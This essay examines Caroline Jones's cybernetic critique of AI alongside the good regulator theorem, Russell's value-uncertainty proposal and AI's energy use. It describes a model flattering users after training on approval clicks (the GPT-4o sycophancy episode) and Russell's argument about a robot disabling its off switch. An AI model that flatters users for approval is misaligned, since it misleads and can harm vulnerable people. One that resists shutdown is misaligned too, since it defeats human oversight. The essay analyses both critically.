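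David Chalmers accepted that minds extend beyond the skull, a view he and Andy Clark had defended in 1998. He counted his smartphone's maps as part of his mind because he trusts them, but not spam, which he doesn't trust. When Jones asked whether he never got spam calls, he conceded that it depends on the app. She wanted a much broader self that includes clothing, heating and architecture, since people would survive perhaps two weeks without them. But her test is about staying alive, whereas Chalmers's is about thinking. A coat keeps its owner alive without carrying any information, so it usually wouldn't count under Bateson's rule either.

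### Does a good regulator need a model?

Jones could have found better support in robotics. Rodney Brooks, who also took part at Edge, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot can use the world itself instead of a stored model, and he had built robots that worked this way.

Cybernetics seems to contain a proof of the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which Roger Conant and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. But Ashby knew how much a machine could do without a map. His Homeostat consisted of four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet. Sartori (2026) explains in *Reimagining AI Perception* that when a magnet moved too far, the machine changed its own settings at random until it was stable again.

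The theorem is easiest to see with a heater. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and the room reaches these temperatures:

| Weather | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 |

Conant and Ashby measure regulation by how little the outcome varies, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each outcome. If a coin toss controls the heater, the room is at 20 degrees half the time, 10 a quarter of the time and 30 a quarter of the time, so *H* is 1.5 bits. If the heater is on when it's cold and off when it's mild, the room is always at 20 and *H* is 0.

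The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same weather, shifting its choices towards whichever outcome is more common overall will lower the entropy, so it wasn't among the best. If two actions give the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. The regulator therefore follows a rule, "on when it's cold, off when it's mild", which Conant and Ashby call a model because the actions match the states.

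This is a very thin kind of model. The proof assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state of the system and that the probabilities are fixed. It does not involve memory or an inner picture, and it measures success by how constant the outcome is, so a room that was always freezing would score just as well. The theorem does not refute Jones, because immune cells that respond in the right way to whatever they meet would satisfy it without any map.

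Later versions of the good regulator theorem pose a stronger challenge to Jones's view. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth considers a regulator that gathers evidence before learning which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, its memory must keep everything the evidence reveals about the state of the system. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which others can recover from its choices. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model.

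Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues (2025) reach a result closer to second-order cybernetics in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. So Jones can explain a thermostat, and perhaps much of what the immune system does, without representation. But she needs it to explain how an animal or a machine plans ahead in many different situations, which is what most people mean by intelligence.

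### Proofs, robots and meaning

In her essay, Jones accuses AI of confusing narrow drills with "actual wisdom". That was a fair description of many systems in 2019, but it no longer is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that on 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A system with no body of its own did this, so some of the hardest intellectual work does not require a body.

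Physical skill is a closer test of Jones's view. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is surprisingly high if bodily skill has to grow out of a body, but the model still failed 39 times, and the robot was simulated rather than real.

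Vision shows a similar weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This fits Jones's suspicion that perception is more than calculation. But the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The exam is also a poor guide to how often models fail in general, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

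None of these results affects her claim about meaning. Jones can say that the proof became part of an intelligent system when mathematicians read it and cared about it, just as Parreno's grid needs a viewer. No benchmark could refute this, because benchmarks measure whether a system gets things right, not whether anything matters to it. But her definition now has a drawback that was easy to overlook in 2019. OpenAI released the proof with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, and it would be correct even if nobody ever read it. If producing it took no intelligence, then "intelligence" no longer covers solving problems that experts had failed to solve for years.

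### Symbiosis, with and without machines

At Edge, Jones introduced the word "symbiontics", from "symbiosis" and "ontic", meaning that which exists. She argues that living together with other organisms is the basic condition of existence. In *Virions*, an essay for *Artforum* written during the Covid-19 pandemic, she extended this argument to viruses and attacked philosophies that begin with the individual. She then curated an exhibition based on the idea, *Symbionts* (2022), with Natalie Bell and Selby Nimrod at the MIT List Visual Arts Center. It featured fourteen artists who treat living materials as collaborators.

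One of them, Jenna Sutela, built a maze for a slime mould. In a catalogue essay quoted by Maju (2023) in *Can the recent revolution in BioArt revise human relationship to the planet?*, Jones refers to the "mysterious cognitive capacities of this brainless navigator". Chris Reid and colleagues explained part of the mystery in 2012, when they showed that a slime mould avoids the slime it has already left behind, which helps it to escape from dead ends. This is better evidence for Jones than the immune system, because the organism has no head and stores its memory of where it has been outside its body.

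Jones also draws a moral from symbiosis, telling Maju that people might learn to "replace competition with collaboration". But biologists commonly count parasitism, such as a tapeworm living in its host, as a form of symbiosis. The preference for reciprocity is a value that Jones brings to the fact that organisms depend on one another.

People can start from symbiosis without sharing Jones's view of AI. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, also traces intelligence to living things' need to interact with their surroundings, but treats it as a kind of computation. Hayles goes further in *Bacteria to AI* (2025). Like Jones, she begins with organisms that live together and wants people to stop treating human minds as the measure of all others. But while Jones relies on living creatures to supply the meaning that a model lacks, Hayles includes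 some forms of AI among the things that can make meaning themselves, along with bacteria, plants, animals and people. She had earlier defined cognition as interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning, which requires neither a brain nor consciousness.

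## What would Jones's reading change in how AI is built and held to account?

Jones ends her essay by urging a return to left cybernetics, the ecological strand she associates with Bateson. At Edge, she proposed to "reboot AI" on the model of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied perception as something animals do while moving through their surroundings. She also wanted artificial systems to help people "acknowledge our embeddedness", meaning their dependence on one another and on the planet. She said that if people can't feel their place in the planet's ecosystems, they deserve to go extinct and will.

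She gives no engineering method and no policy. She doesn't explain how anyone would train a rebooted AI, how they would measure its success, or who could stop it. Some practical consequences do follow from her view of intelligence, but they are inferences, and Jones states none of them:

- If intelligence belongs to a whole circuit, the thing to assess is the model together with its users, its owner and its surroundings.
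- If people in the circuit are to be more than the rowers on the steersman's ship, those whom a system affects need a channel that actually changes it.
- If observers belong to the systems they describe, designers must count themselves and their incentives as part of what they design.

A joint study by OpenAI and MIT is an example of assessing a model together with its users. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who saw the chatbot as a friend were also more likely to suffer, according to the MIT Media Lab, which warns that these are correlations. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more.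 Still, tests of the model without its users could not have raised the question of whether heavy use harms people.

### Corporations and parts of persons

Jones takes her explanation of what goes wrong inside companies from Bateson. She writes that corporations merely simulate "aggregates of parts of persons" and make profit-maximizing decisions cut off from "wider and wiser parts of the mind". In the original 1968 passage, Bateson imagines a Mr Smith whose company expects him to think only of its purposes when he enters the board room, and to set aside whatever else he knows or cares about.

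Bateson's version is less bleak than Jones's. He adds that Smith, mercifully, can't entirely shut out the rest of his mind, so it still influences some decisions. This raises the question of how that influence reaches a company's decisions and how long it lasts. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. Jones's charges about automated weapons and Google leave out the years in between, when the employees' objections had an effect but nothing bound the company to respect them.

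Jones names a taxi driver's loss of work to self-driving cars as a harm, but she suggests no way for him to affect the decision to replace him. He isn't a customer, so the company can improve its cars for years using passengers' ratings without ever hearing from him.

The philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) reviewed *Possible Minds* in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* and regretted that Brockman had not prioritized political economy when choosing the contributors. He found Jones's chapter interesting for its untaken paths. Jones is an exception among the contributors because she names and accuses companies. At Edge, she also argued that corporate interests decide what people can find out. Monsanto wanted to sell its weedkiller Roundup, she said, so it was hard to get research done on whether people living near its fields had more autoimmune disease. When she was rebuilding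 her immune system with probiotics, she could learn that a product contained some kind of yeast but not the exact organism, which was proprietary.

She is less of an exception on remedies. Selinger criticizes another contributor, the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, for comparing big corporations to nonhuman machines without proposing a realistic way to limit their power. Jones doesn't propose one either. She quotes Bateson on corporations and moves straight on to his larger Mind. Selinger favours measures such as the bans on facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville. These suit the second inference better than anything in Jones's essay, because people scanned by a camera have no product to rate but can vote for a city council.

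### Russell's reading of Wiener

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his essay for *Possible Minds*, draws a different lesson from Wiener than Jones does. Wiener warned that if people use a machine they can't effectively interfere with, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell compares the danger to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An AI told to make the oceans less acidic might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere in the process.

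His solution is a machine that is uncertain about its purpose and learns it by watching people. In his example, Harriet likes both paper clips and staples, and her satisfaction with *p* clips and *s* staples is

satisfaction = θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*

where θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Her robot, Robby, begins with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet makes two items while Robby watches, and Robby then makes 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

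| Harriet makes | Worth to her | Robby then makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Harriet's best choice is to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. She acts differently because Robby is learning from her, and her actions in turn change Robby's, so the two form a coupled system.

The same uncertainty gives a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0. If it lets Harriet decide, and she knows whether the plan is good or harmful, she stops it when it is harmful and the average rises to 5. A robot certain that the plan was good would expect no gain from letting her decide.

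Though their vocabularies differ, Russell and Jones both object to an AI that pursues intelligence for its own sake, and both put a person inside the system. But in Russell's example the robot, Robby, serves only one person, Harriet, with no company between them. Russell admits that machines will have to settle conflicts between people's preferences, yet he expects the market to help, because a domestic robot that cooked the family cat would ruin its industry. Jones would be unlikely to accept that reliance on the market. She, however, never explains how a machine could find out what people want. This omission is at least as serious as Russell's, because even a machine thoroughly embedded in its environment can pursue the wrong goal.

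Critics of disembodied intelligence can still disagree about whether AI should adapt to people or people to AI. Like Jones, the think tank Antikythera denies that AI is a "disembodied virtual brain", but it asks how societies might align themselves with AI, and it values machines that think unlike people. Jones worries that people are becoming "the tools of our tools", which puts her closer to Russell.

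### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

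A small example shows how that can happen. One user mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose training compares that reply with a frank one, using invented scores and the simplest possible rule:

reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score

| Reply | Main score | Approval score | Reward if *w* = 0.1 | Reward if *w* = 0.5 |
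|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will probably fail" | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| "It has potential" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Once *w* passes 3/7, or about 0.43, the training favours flattery, even though neither reply has changed and users have honestly reported which one they liked. The feedback loop works, but it steers the model towards winning users' approval.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". It also said that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss exactly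 that problem. Whichever account is right, the testers' unease is a good example of what Bateson meant by the wider parts of the mind, and OpenAI overruled it because the numbers looked good.

One of those numbers was how often people came back. Four employees told the reporters that users were more likely to return daily to the new version, which the company called HH. An account limited to the model and its training would leave this out. A second-order account would include the managers who chose the measure and the company's need to justify its valuation. It would also help explain why the flattery continued after OpenAI withdrew HH. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restored version was also too flattering, but it had gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

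Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. But the cases show a weakness in the thumbs-down button. A user whom a chatbot has persuaded that he is a genius is satisfied for a while, and his family, who may know better, have no button to press. Families can go to court instead. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

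OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would catch flattery that soon becomes annoying, but not the kind people go on enjoying. The company also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. It committed more firmly to blocking future releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when user tests looked good.

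Users' response to losing GPT-4o makes the second inference harder to apply. GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was less validating, and some people felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back after paying subscribers asked for it, partly because they liked its warmth, and that their feedback shaped later models. So these users had a channel that changed the system, and they used it to recover a model with a record of flattery. When OpenAI set a final retirement date of 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, and reported that they were in revolt. They knew what they wanted, and it would be arrogant to dismiss all of them as victims. OpenAI also had its own reasons to listen. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting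 with users, and linked to a memo that set a year-end goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

The case also counts against Jones's fondness for machines that people adapt to. The Senster rewarded visitors for speaking softly, and ChatGPT rewarded some users for coming back. Both are coupled systems. ChatGPT was the more impressive by that measure, because training on users' clicks changed the model too. They differ in the behavior each loop encouraged, which is Russell's question about purpose. Second-order cybernetics requires OpenAI to include itself in its description of the system, but it doesn't determine which signal the company should choose.

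### Electricity and its neighbours

Jones's essay doesn't discuss the electricity that AI uses. Anyone taking an ecological view of AI would have to, and would also have to decide whether to measure energy per task or total use. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the energy that AI uses per task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Yet data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at those focused on AI rose by 50%. The agency expects the total for all data centres to reach about 950 TWh in 2030.

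The total rises because more people use AI, and because making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. This rise is the clearest support for assessing the whole system, since someone who measured only the model would report a very large energy saving. It also shows how Jones's wish for machines that make people aware of their dependence on the planet could backfire. A chatbot that displayed the energy used for each text reply would show a tiny number, which would probably reassure people.

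The global burden is still modest. Data centres will account for around 3% of the world's electricity demand in 2030, and the IEA expects them to produce about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035. They don't always raise electricity prices. Where there is spare supply, a large, steady customer can lower prices by making fuller use of power plants and grids. But global averages don't show the burden on people who live near data centres.

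In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in south Memphis, Tennessee, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company wanted more power than the grid could quickly supply, so it brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines, and residents spoke against them at a public hearing that month. In June, the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. In July, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

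The residents did get a hearing, but only after the turbines were running. Their complaint was about the air, so anything they typed into xAI's chatbot would have been irrelevant. Other towns may face the same problem, because slow grid connections are pushing American developers towards on-site gas generators. For the second inference to mean anything here, neighbours need a say before a company switches the generators on, and someone with the power to refuse must hear them.

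### Smaller machines

In her September 2025 talk *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs*, Lori Emerson is more specific than Jones about what to build. She calls for small, local, limited and ecologically minded versions of AI. Emerson works in media archaeology, the study of forgotten or abandoned technologies, and draws on Pickering, Ashby, Beer and Hui. She borrows Hui's idea of "technodiversity", that different places should develop their own technology and their own ways of thinking about it. Jones wants to "turn back", but Emerson doubts that a return is possible and recovers old ideas in order to move beyond the present.

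She is also more candid about money, and expects that such machines will probably never be profitable. Somebody other than an investor, such as a university or a city, would therefore have to pay for them, but Emerson doesn't say who. She doesn't describe a working system either, although she asks scholars to look for actual technology that embodies Hui's ideas.

In the talk, Emerson treated the prediction that AI would soon prove unsolved theorems as an astonishing claim with little or no evidence, but the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson reported came about a year later. Her case for small machines doesn't depend on that judgement, since a town could reasonably prefer a weaker system that it controls.

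A small model running on a town's own computers would have no distant owner counting how many users come back each day, and it wouldn't need a hall full of turbines. It could still flatter people if its makers trained it on users' approval, and a faulty version would be harder to recall. OpenAI could replace a bad update for hundreds of millions of people in about a day because it controlled every copy. If thousands of towns ran their own copies, each would have to notice the fault for itself and decide to fix it.
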